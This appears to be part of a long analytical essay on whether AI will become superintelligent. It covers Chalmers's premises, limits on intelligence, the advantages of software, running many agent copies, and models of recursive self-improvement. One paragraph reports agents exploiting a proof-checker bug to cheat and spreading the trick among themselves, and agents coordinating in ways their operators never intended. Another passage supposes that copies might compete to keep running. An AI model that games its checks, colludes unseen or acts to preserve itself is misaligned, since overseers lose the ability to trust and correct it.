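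A system's level of performance can also depend on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of the games' levels it used fewer actions than the median person tested. Much of the shortfall in the first score came from the model losing its reasoning between requests, so that score alone would understate its ability.

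### Whether human-level AI has already arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the chat models of that year already counted as AGI. They based this on the models' generality. The first general-purpose electronic computer was slow and unreliable but still general-purpose, and they thought people would come to see the first language models the same way.

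Genewein and colleagues disagree, and their list of weaknesses includes continual learning (picking up new skills after training and keeping them), very long tasks and robust planning. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, make a similar complaint about memory: current systems mostly store it outside the model, and they revise their beliefs inconsistently when new evidence comes in. (Many of the systems they survey are several years old, so this says less about the best models of late 2026.)

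The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the usual tests of intelligence leave out some of our most important abilities, such as choosing worthwhile goals and judging when to abandon them. The low TASTE scores fit this complaint fairly well.

People disagree about whether AGI has arrived mostly because they use different standards for it. A typical person who starts a new job is much better at it six months later, and people who consider that improvement essential will say that AGI hasn't arrived. Others count the separate tasks that a person can finish at a desk in an afternoon, and AI does most of those at least as well as the typical person.

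Step two doesn't depend on whether human-level AI has already arrived. If it arrived in 2023, AI has since gone well past that level at mathematics and programming. If it has not arrived, a defender of step two has to worry about the abilities AI still lacks, because strength in mathematics doesn't guarantee that those abilities will improve too.

### The extension premise

Chalmers called his version of step two the extension premise: if there is human-level AI, then soon afterwards, absent defeaters, there will be AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "Soon" meant within decades. The step therefore has to cover the whole range from an average person to the best who has ever lived. His argument for it goes as follows:

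1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, people will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
3. Extending the method will yield AI that is more intelligent than any human.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. This definition makes premises 2 and 3 true almost automatically, so the argument depends on premise 1. A method that engineers could improve up to human level but no further would not count as extendible for this argument.

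Some ways of creating human-level intelligence clearly can't be improved to create greater intelligence. Chalmers gives the example of human reproduction, since better sex would not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem. Once an emulation behaves as the original person would, further improvement only makes it a more exact copy of someone with ordinary human intelligence.

One of Chalmers's two arguments for the first step relies on emulation. If emulation turned out to be the only way to reach human level, the first step would be true but the second would still be in doubt. Chalmers replied that emulations would help people find an extendible method, because researchers could study them, modify them or run them on faster hardware as additional researchers. He also argued that if AI is possible at all, some process of learning or artificial evolution should be able to produce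 it, as evolution produced us.

AI companies turned to machine learning, which looks extendible. A procedure adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs improve, and engineers can enlarge the network, train it for longer, give it more data or improve the procedure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that over the past decade, computing power per dollar has multiplied by about 1.5 each year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Together, these increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that trend continued, a company that reached human level would have about ten times as much effective computing power a year later.

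It is unclear whether a tenfold increase in scale would be enough to take AI past human level. Scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to its size and the amount of data and computing used to train it, have been accurate within the range researchers have tested. They contain no term for human ability, so they give no reason to expect improvement to stop at human level, but they also don't predict that any particular skill will exceed it.

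Language models learn from human writing, which is a reason to expect them to end up about as capable as the people they imitate. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. Someone who writes "we heated the sample and it turned blue" only had to look at the sample, but a model has to know some chemistry to predict the word "blue". Predicting human text perfectly would therefore take far more than human ability. But no model predicts perfectly, and a model could improve its predictions for a long time by learning about spelling and style instead of chemistry.

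AI training no longer depends only on human text. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and surpassed every human player without studying human games. Developers can train language models in a similar way on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a proof in Lean or a program that has to pass tests.

This probably explains much of the uneven profile. Nobody has an automatic way to check whether a research proposal is promising. If the only training signal comes from human raters, a model that learns to agree with them perfectly has only learned to reproduce their judgement. A defender of step two can reply that proposals eventually succeed or fail, and that these outcomes will provide the missing signal. But each outcome may take years to learn, and training needs many thousands of examples.

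Klainerman makes this an objection in principle. Present systems pursue objectives that people supply, such as predicting the next word or earning a reward, and he asks what the objective would have been for discovering calculus or evolution. He thinks that solving famous problems makes AI more like the mathematician Abel, who proved that no formula built from arithmetic and roots solves every fifth-degree equation. In his view, nobody has shown that AI can do what Galois did when he found the theory of symmetry that explains Abel's result and transformed algebra.

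Problem-solving and concept-making are hard to separate, though the contrast is fair. The AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture relies on a new kind of error-correcting code, which Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". The model created the code to reach the goal it had been given, without being asked for one, and mathematicians have often invented concepts for the same reason. It is still unknown whether anyone else will find the code useful, and Galois's ideas took decades to catch on. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to be superhuman at definitions and conjectures as well as proofs within a few years. Klainerman calls this forecast irresponsible.

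### How much room there is above us

Someone who still rejects the extension premise can claim that AI could not get past human level. Chalmers considers three reasons this might be true. Humans may already be as intelligent as a system could be. We may be at a local maximum, with no easy path from systems like us to more intelligent ones. Or human level may be the highest that human engineers can reach. He finds none of these very plausible.

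Differences between people are evidence against the claim that human intelligence is the maximum possible. John von Neumann's brain had roughly the same size and design as anyone else's, yet he could do things that almost nobody else could, so intelligence can go at least somewhat beyond that of a typical person. Evolution is also unlikely to have reached the maximum, since the brain had to fit through a birth canal and survive on a hunter's diet. Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we may be the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, because we started one almost as soon as we could.

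The idea that human intelligence is a local maximum is more plausible as a claim about brains. Even if every slight change to the human brain's design made it worse, we would learn little about today's AI systems, because they are not small variations on a brain.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that biology has not limited human ability for a long time. We differ little biologically from our ancestors of ten thousand years ago, but we can do vastly more because of our tools and knowledge. They therefore think AI should be compared with a team of trained people and their tools. They accept that AI is far better than such people at chess, but they think few important tasks are like chess. In many other tasks, they argue, some error is unavoidable because the world is unpredictable, and people are already close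 to the minimum. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The standard penalty for a bad forecast, the Brier score, shows how this could be true. If an event has a probability p and someone forecasts q, the expected penalty is

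(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

No forecaster can reduce the second term. Suppose a candidate's true chance of winning is 60%. A perfect forecaster says 60% and has an expected penalty of 0.24, while a mediocre one says 70% and has an expected penalty of 0.25. However intelligent a forecaster is, it can improve on the mediocre one by at most 0.01.

But p depends on what the forecaster knows. For someone who could absorb every local newspaper and every voter's public posts, the same election might be 90% certain, and the unavoidable penalty would fall from 0.24 to 0.09. Computer models have added roughly a day of useful range per decade to weather forecasts since 1950, when someone might have thought that the weather five days ahead was a matter of luck. Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly reply that people made those forecasts, using tools, but the improvement shows that an apparent limit on prediction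 can be a limit on computing. Their forecasting claim is still reasonable for elections, where the relevant events may not have happened yet and more reading might not help much.

They stress that most persuasion experiments ask subjects to give up little or nothing. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that the model, when given a few personal details about its opponent, was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. But that study tested opinions, and people have more reason to be on their guard when asked to empty their bank accounts than when asked to change their minds about a debating topic. Still, human fraudsters talk people into emptying their accounts every day, so at least some people can be persuaded even when they have a lot to lose.

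Chess and Go are the usual reply to the claim that humans are near the limit. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, with a large literature and professional schools, when a DeepMind program won 60 straight online games against top players around the start of 2017. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Experts had underestimated how much better than them a player could be, and they had not discovered this from their own play.

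Chess also suggests that any advantage people with tools have over AI alone may be temporary. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a chess engine could beat the engine alone, because the person contributed something the engine lacked. The engines kept improving, and today the human partner adds almost nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already made an exception for board games, so the mathematics of 2026 is stronger evidence against them. Mathematicians are trained people with computers and a shared literature, and they had worked on these problems for decades or more. Unavoidable error turned out not to be the reason they couldn't prove VP ≠ VNP. Narayanan and Kapoor could make an exception for mathematics too, since a proof is right or wrong regardless of luck. But the same is true of finding a flaw in a program, designing a chip or improving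 a learning algorithm, so the exceptions would then cover most of the technical work that the rest of the argument needs. Their case is strongest for politics and social life, where a superintelligence might have only somewhat better judgment than the best people.

### The limits that do exist

Genewein and colleagues list several limits that apply to any intelligence. No signal travels faster than light. Physics limits how fast a given mass can compute, how much information can fit in a given space, and how little energy it takes to erase a bit. Experiments happen in real time, so finding out what a drug does over ten years may take ten years, unless a good enough simulation is available. Building things takes time and materials. Measurements are never perfectly precise. Gödel's theorem and Turing's halting problem show that some questions can't be settled by any fixed procedure, and many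 others would take an impractical amount of computing to answer.

Most of these limits are very far above human level. Erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. On Carlsmith's central estimate, about 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain. Even if each operation erased a hundred bits, the same power could support tens of thousands of times as much computing before reaching this limit.

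Logical limits on computation apply to people at least as much as to machines. Aaronson is 96% confident that P ≠ NP, which would mean that many important scheduling and routing problems have no efficient method that solves every case. But this limit concerns the worst cases, and people and programs often find good solutions to the cases that arise in practice.

In one recent case, we can measure how far the best human result was from the limit. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and since the late 1960s mathematicians have tried to find the smallest possible ω. By 2025 they had brought it down to about 2.37. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models then proved that the answer is exactly 9/4, so no intelligence will ever do better. For matrices with a million rows, the difference is a factor of about five, if we ignore constant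 factors. Human results are therefore sometimes close to the limit, but the mathematicians who held this record did not know how close they were. Aaronson often heard colleagues say with great confidence that the true value was 2, which would have made the gap in the exponent three times as large.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems, and that diminishing returns or limits on computing power are more likely to determine where it stops. The simplest methods for approximating AIXI need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal gain in intelligence, and today's learning methods may have flaws that more computing power cannot fix. Either problem could make progress very slow or expensive, perhaps for decades. But progress would stop at human level only if the costs became prohibitive just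 as machines matched the people who built them, and nobody has found a reason why that should happen.

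## Technical advantages of software over brains

The third step of the argument is that software has technical advantages over brains, which could make a human-level system superintelligent even if the quality of its thinking never improved.

### Three lists of advantages

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) covers both AI and "uploads" (emulated human brains). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* separates advantages of hardware from advantages of software. Genewein and colleagues list only the advantages that grow as computers get more powerful. The three lists overlap heavily.

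| | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Serial and parallel processing power | Faster elements, faster internal signals | Internal processing speed |
| Input and output | Better communication between minds | Better sensors | Input and output speed |
| Memory | Larger working memory | Storage capacity | Working memory and memorisation |
| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
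| Pooling | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | Sharing of learning experiences |
| Hardware | Upgrades | More elements, longer life | Moving from one computer to another |
| Editing | Better algorithms, new mental modules, changed motivation | Editability, new modules | Discussed under self-improvement |
| Shared goals | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination | Discussed under groups of agents |
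| Freedom from human biases | Included | Not a separate item | Absent |

Of these advantages, freedom from human biases has held up least well. Sotala thought an AI might never have such biases, but language models learn from human writing and have picked up many of them along with our knowledge.

### Speed, bandwidth and memory

Bostrom points out that a nerve cell fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs through about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals also travel faster in a computer. In five milliseconds, a signal in the fastest nerve fibres covers about 60 centimetres and light covers 1,500 kilometres. A brain the size of a building would therefore be very slow to act as a single unit, but a computer that size need not be.

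These ratios don't mean that AI thinks ten million times as fast as people, because the brain makes up for its slow parts by running billions of them at once, and a language model needs a huge number of operations for every word. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.3 trillion bytes a second. If a model uses 100 billion bytes of weights per token, one H100 can write at most 33 tokens a second in any one conversation, which is roughly ten times as fast as a person talks. Splitting the model across several chips makes it faster, until sending data between them takes up most of the time.

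Once a chip has read one of a model's weights from memory, it can use that weight for many conversations before reading the next. The operator of a given set of chips can therefore run a few fast copies of the model or many slower ones, and the slower ones usually produce more words in total. Running a very large number of copies at very high speed, as some forecasts predict, would require enough hardware for both.

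Sotala notes that even a 10% speed advantage gives a mind more than an extra month of thinking time over its rivals each year.

Software has a larger advantage in bandwidth, the rate at which information goes in and out. A person reading 250 words a minute takes nearly seven hours to read a 100,000-word book. Genewein and colleagues report that current language models can take in several books in seconds.

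The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people benefit from being able to take in and pass on so little information, because this forces them to form compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that can take in everything might never need to. Genewein and colleagues think training on human writing gives AI models at least some human abstractions, but they are not sure this is enough. Another reply is that an AI model's weights take up far less space than its training text, so it also has to compress what it takes in.

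People can keep about four unrelated items in mind at once. Many language models accept a million tokens, about as much text as seven novels, and can use any sentence in it, though less reliably as the text gets longer. This helps with the task at hand, but people are still better at learning a new skill on the job and retaining it.

### Copying, pooling and editing

A trained AI is a file, so it can be copied much faster than a person can be raised and educated. By the figures Sotala used, raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and the child might need close to three decades before doing some kinds of work. If an AI has a trillion weights of one byte each, a fast data-centre link carrying 400 billion bits a second can send a copy in 20 seconds. Training the first copy may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but each later copy costs only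 the use of the hardware.

Unlike a human brain, an AI system can be copied with all of its training and, if the operator wants, its memory of a half-finished task. An operator could save an agent that had spent a week getting to know a large program, start a hundred agents from that point and give each a different bug to fix.

Copies can also pool what they learn. During training, each copy works through different examples and calculates how every weight should change to reduce its errors. The computers average these changes and apply the average to all the copies, so each one learns from every example. For a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, one set of changes is 200 billion bytes, which the same link can send in four seconds. Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that human speech conveys about 39 bits a second. At that rate, conveying the same changes in speech would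 take about 1,300 years.

Companies already train models this way, but pooling is much weaker once a model is deployed. Its weights usually stay fixed, so copies mostly share discoveries by writing them down for one another, as people do. An agent may also learn less from records of others' experience than from its own. Genewein and colleagues warn that a learner watching others act can miss causal information it needs. For example, a recording of a surgeon doesn't show what would have happened if the surgeon had cut somewhere else.

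A program can also improve by moving to a better computer or by using better algorithms. Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed amount of AI work now falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

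The most optimistic claims in the older lists were about editing. Sotala imagined an AI that read its own design documents, replaced a slow algorithm with a better one from a published paper and built itself new mental modules. Yudkowsky proposed a "codic cortex" that would perceive the structure of programs as directly as we perceive colour.

Today's neural networks are hard to edit directly, because nobody can read billions of weights and find the procedure that needs fixing. Engineers mostly change a model by training it further, which can have side effects. Unlike a teacher with a student, though, they can try changes on many copies, test them all and keep the best. Sotala accepted that several of the advantages would shrink if minds turned out to be hard to understand and modify, as neural networks have so far.

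### How many copies would be enough

To meet Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence, a system must beat tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years, and do it about ten times as fast. Ten thousand experts, the smallest group that could qualify, would together put in 100,000 years of work, which the system would have to match in about one year.

A full-time expert works about 2,000 hours a year. A copy that never stops works 8,760 hours, and if it also thinks ten times as fast, it does

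10 × 8,760 / 2,000 = 43.8 expert-years of work per year.

If work simply added up, about 2,300 copies (100,000 / 43.8) would be enough. This assumes that each copy is as good as an expert, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. For example, thousands of typical people could not do the work of thousands of surgeons, however fast they worked.

Work doesn't simply add up, because some steps have to wait for others. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the rule for this. If a fraction f of a job can be split among n workers and the rest must be done in sequence, the job goes faster than it would with one worker by a factor of

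1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Suppose a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, so that f is 0.9. Ten copies are then 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred copies are 9.2 times as fast, and no number of copies is more than ten times as fast. A single copy would need about 2,300 years to finish, and 2,300 copies would need about 229 years rather than the target of one year.

Amdahl's law also applies to people, however. If a tenth of those 100,000 years of work had to be done in sequence, ten thousand experts would need more than ten thousand years. If they can finish a job in ten years, its longest chain of sequential steps contains at most ten years of work. A copy that does 43.8 years of work per year would finish that chain in 12 weeks. Even if all the other copies were idle during those weeks, about 3,000 copies could still finish the job within the year. Amdahl's law therefore limits what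 extra copies can achieve, but faster copies finish the sequential part sooner. Sotala points out that organisations can hire more people but cannot make each one think faster.

Faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. Suppose the experts' ten years included one year of waiting for results that nobody could hurry. The copies could do the other nine years' thinking in 11 weeks, but they would still have to wait a year for the results, so they would just miss the target. If the experts spent half of the ten years waiting, the copies would need more than five years. They could shorten some waits by running experiments in parallel or simulating them, but in fields such as medicine, waiting could easily cancel most of the advantage. Mathematics involves almost no waiting, and much of programming involves little.

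The computer scientist John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems. The part of the work that can be split among processors grows, while the sequential part stays about the same. Extra copies of an AI may therefore be most useful for trying more approaches to a problem or checking more cases, even when they can't produce the first answer sooner.

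### How many agents the hardware can run

The number of copies is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated how much work AI agents could do on all the chips sold so far. According to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, this capacity grew 4.6-fold while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, it doubles about every five and a half months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that a new chip can be a much bigger improvement for running models than its raw speed suggests. One reason is that a chip with faster memory can read a model's weights more quickly, so it can write more tokens without doing arithmetic any faster.

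In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers are likely to produce from 2025 to 2027. From projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, they calculated how many chips could be made and how many agents each could run at once. If all those chips ran the most capable current models continuously, they would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion employees.

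Even the lowest of these figures is 1,400 times the 100,000 years of work in the example. If an hour of a current agent's work were worth an hour of an expert's, and if the work of many agents could be combined without loss, less than a thousandth of the new chips would be enough to run a superintelligence. Few people would expect that of today's models, so the limit must be what each agent can do or how well agents work together. Li and Bye stress that they counted hours and that the quality of the work varies.

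AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is more aggressive. It predicted that by the end of 2027, a leading company would be able to use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. This forecast depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency and assumes that someone has already built the superintelligence.

Demand for computing power may also exceed supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage is probably near if current trends continue, especially for the long tasks that agents do, and that it would raise the price of the best models. A lab that wanted to run a million copies of a model for its own use would have to give up customers who could have used the same chips.

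Brains use much less energy than AI chips. If one 700-watt H100 does the work of one brain, it needs 35 times as much power. This hardly matters for a single worker. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip's electricity costs seven cents an hour, far less than anybody's wage, and one chip can often run several agents at once. Energy use matters more for very large populations. A billion such chips would draw 700 gigawatts, more than the average electricity consumption of the United States.

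### What adding agents achieves

Bostrom uses the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing one. Companies and research fields are weak versions of this, and the writer James Bach argued in 2010 that AGI would only give us more of the same. Sotala replied that organisations lose efficiency as they grow and that smaller groups inside them often divert them from their original purpose. The economist Mancur Olson had explained part of this in 1965. When everyone benefits from a result that one person's effort barely affects, each member has a reason to leave the work to others.

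Copies of an AI that share a goal might not compete with each other, depending on the goal. Two copies have no reason to compete if both want a bridge finished, but they would have a reason to if each wanted to be the one that keeps running.

Copies of an AI might also need less management. Ten thousand people form about 50 million pairs, too many for everyone to talk to everyone, so organisations pass information through layers of managers, and some of it gets lost at each layer. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. But the executive can only consider a limited amount of text at once. If that limit is a million tokens, 2,300 copies could each submit a report of about 430 tokens, or one page.

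Experiments with groups of agents have given mixed results. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues (2024) had a language model attempt the same software bugs repeatedly. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each, and produced at least one working fix for 56% with 250 attempts. The attempts needed no coordination, and automatic tests could identify the working fixes. On problems without such tests, the usual ways of choosing among the answers, such as taking the most common one, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

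In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving each the same amount of computation. On financial analysis, which the agents could divide up, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The agents used part of their computation to talk to one another, which left less for planning. Using a team also tended to help little, or to hurt performance, on tasks that a single agent could already do fairly well.

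Both experiments used models that are now well behind the best, so the exact figures are out of date. The overall pattern will probably last, because Amdahl's law predicts it. Genewein and colleagues add that groups of agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial, since the agents may be the same model given different instructions. Human organisations gain a great deal from real specialists, but nobody yet knows how much groups of AI agents would gain if their members had different training.

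### Shared errors and lone geniuses

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them may add little. Suppose each copy estimates some quantity, the errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the copies' errors are independent, the average of their estimates keeps getting more accurate as copies are added. But with a correlation of only 0.1 between errors, the average of a million copies is no more accurate than that of ten independent estimators.

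Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This isn't very surprising, since companies train their models on much of the same text. People share errors too, and whole scientific fields have been wrong for decades. But ten thousand experts have all had different experiences, and it may take deliberate effort to give copies of a model similar variety.

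Close communication can make the problem worse. In a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues describe, a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that allowed it to replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, so the agents did not all behave alike, but they had no means of stopping the cheats. (Agents can also coordinate in ways their operators never intended, as a large group did during an OpenAI test in July 2026.)

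Even many varied copies of an AI may not be able to replace a genius. If each copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding the right idea, 3,000 copies have a 95% chance that at least one will find it. But if the idea is beyond all of them, no number of copies will find it. Someone also has to recognise the idea. A computer can do this for a proof, but the best models judge research proposals poorly, which suggests that a group of them could produce a brilliant proposal and overlook it.

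In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves and said he had never put so much effort into a game. The typical voter would have lost very quickly, but together the voters did far better because they could examine many lines of play and follow their best analysts. So a crowd can come close to matching a genius, at least at a game where people can check one another's analysis.

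A crowd of AIs can also train a better individual. When AlphaZero learned chess, its network suggested moves and a search explored several hundred continuations. Training then adjusted the network to suggest immediately what the search had taken much longer to find, so the next search began with better suggestions. Genewein and colleagues think language models may already be improving in a similar way, with the best results of long computation becoming training data for the next model. Outside games and proofs, however, it is difficult to tell which results are best.

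## Whether AI that does AI research would improve explosively

AI already helps to improve AI when a company trains a new model on the best results of an older one. Step four of the argument is that this help will grow, because AI research is intellectual work and more capable systems will be better at it. Chalmers called his version of this step the amplification premise. It says that if there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be AI far more intelligent than any human, unless something prevents it.

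### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports the premise with a more careful version of Good's reasoning. He calls the first system that surpasses all humans AI₁ and supposes it is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio δ.

1. If there is AI above human level, there is an AI₁.
2. Every AIₙ will, absent defeaters, create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio.
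3. If this goes on for long enough, one of the systems will be superintelligent.

If δ is 1.1 and superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to it. Suppose the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. The total is then

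1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

The machines could go on designing better machines for ever and never get more than about 21% above where they started. (Diminishing returns don't always produce a ceiling. If the gains were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, each being 10% divided by the number of the generation, there would be no upper limit. But it would take more than 600 generations just to double.)

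Chalmers replies that a 10% gain might well lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. He says that even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability, like the one between Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. This example is weak evidence, because Turing had decades of mathematical logic to build on, and his success doesn't show how much a slightly better Turing would have added. Chalmers's stronger point is that the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

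It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Bales and colleagues point out that the thesis makes sense only if one can multiply amounts of intelligence, and perhaps one can only rank them. The finishing order of a race shows who was faster, but not how many times faster. Chalmers suggests replacing intelligence with any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, as long as the abilities we care about rise along with it. That makes the argument easier to test, but it requires showing that better programming also brings better science or strategy.

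### A model of the feedback loop

Another way around the measurement problem is to use a quantity with real units. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how Tom Davidson and colleagues did this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). They consider AI that can do research as well as people can, and let A stand for its efficiency, the amount of research labour it supplies per unit of computing power. A then grows according to an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

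dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1 − β).

Here L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because many of them try the same ideas or get in each other's way. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth once A has quadrupled.

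With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth would therefore keep slowing down. But when AI does the research, the supply of labour grows with A. It equals C · A, where C is the available computing power, and substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = c · (C · A)^λ · A^(1 − β) = k · A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β and k = c · C^λ.

If C stays fixed, growth accelerates in percentage terms only when r is above 1, or equivalently when λ is larger than β. Each improvement supplies more research labour but also makes the next improvement harder to find, and r is above 1 when the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty.

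The table shows how A grows from a starting value of 1 when k is 1 per year.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | No finite value |

With r = 0.8 the solution is A = (1 + t/5)^5, which gives a 32-fold gain after five years. With r = 1.2 it is A = 1/(1 − t/5)^5, which passes every finite level within five years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The claim is that growth could follow this curve for a while, perhaps over a very large range of abilities, before something stops it.

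In the first row, after a year, the curve that will blow up and the curve that won't differ by about 20%. Measures of AI progress are hardly precise enough to distinguish them, so they would give little warning.

Since A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of research labour, not in intelligence. Ord regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), however, points out that if researchers differed only in how much work they do, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, so the paper separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion in efficiency alone might produce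 a huge number of mediocre researchers.

### Why the length of a cycle matters

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice it happens in cycles, in which researchers change something, train a model and start using the new model. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become explosive.

If r is again 1.2 but the gains arrive once a year, A grows from 1 to 2, 4.3, 10, 26 and, after five years, 76. This is still faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

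Ord proves that A can blow up by a finite date only if the total length of all the cycles is finite. The gains must also add up without limit, but they don't have to get any bigger. Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the next six months, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. But if the cycles shrank only to a half, a third and a quarter of the first one's length, and so on, their total length would be infinite, and A would not blow up by any finite date, however much each cycle achieved.

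It seems very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. In Ord's examples, an AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developing a better method of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slower loops produced improvements too. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the cycles, continue at a faster exponential rate once the cycles could get no shorter, and then level off.

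Growth could still be very fast without a singularity. If the shortest possible cycle were a month and each cycle doubled A, A would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord's result does rule out a machine going from human level to the limits of physics over a weekend, at least if each improvement requires training a new model.

The loop could also run across several companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper, models several organisations that learn from one another. In the model, the industry as a whole can be self-amplifying even when no organisation would be on its own, so a company that looked only at its own research might wrongly conclude that the feedback was too weak to matter.

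### Estimates of r

Research can get harder over time whether r is above or below 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. People often cite this as evidence against an explosion, but density rose by a factor of millions over the same period, and on the paper's estimates β is only about a fifth of λ. If chips designed their own successors and needed nothing but research labour, r would be above 1. For the United States economy as a whole, the paper puts β at about three times λ, which would put r well below 1.

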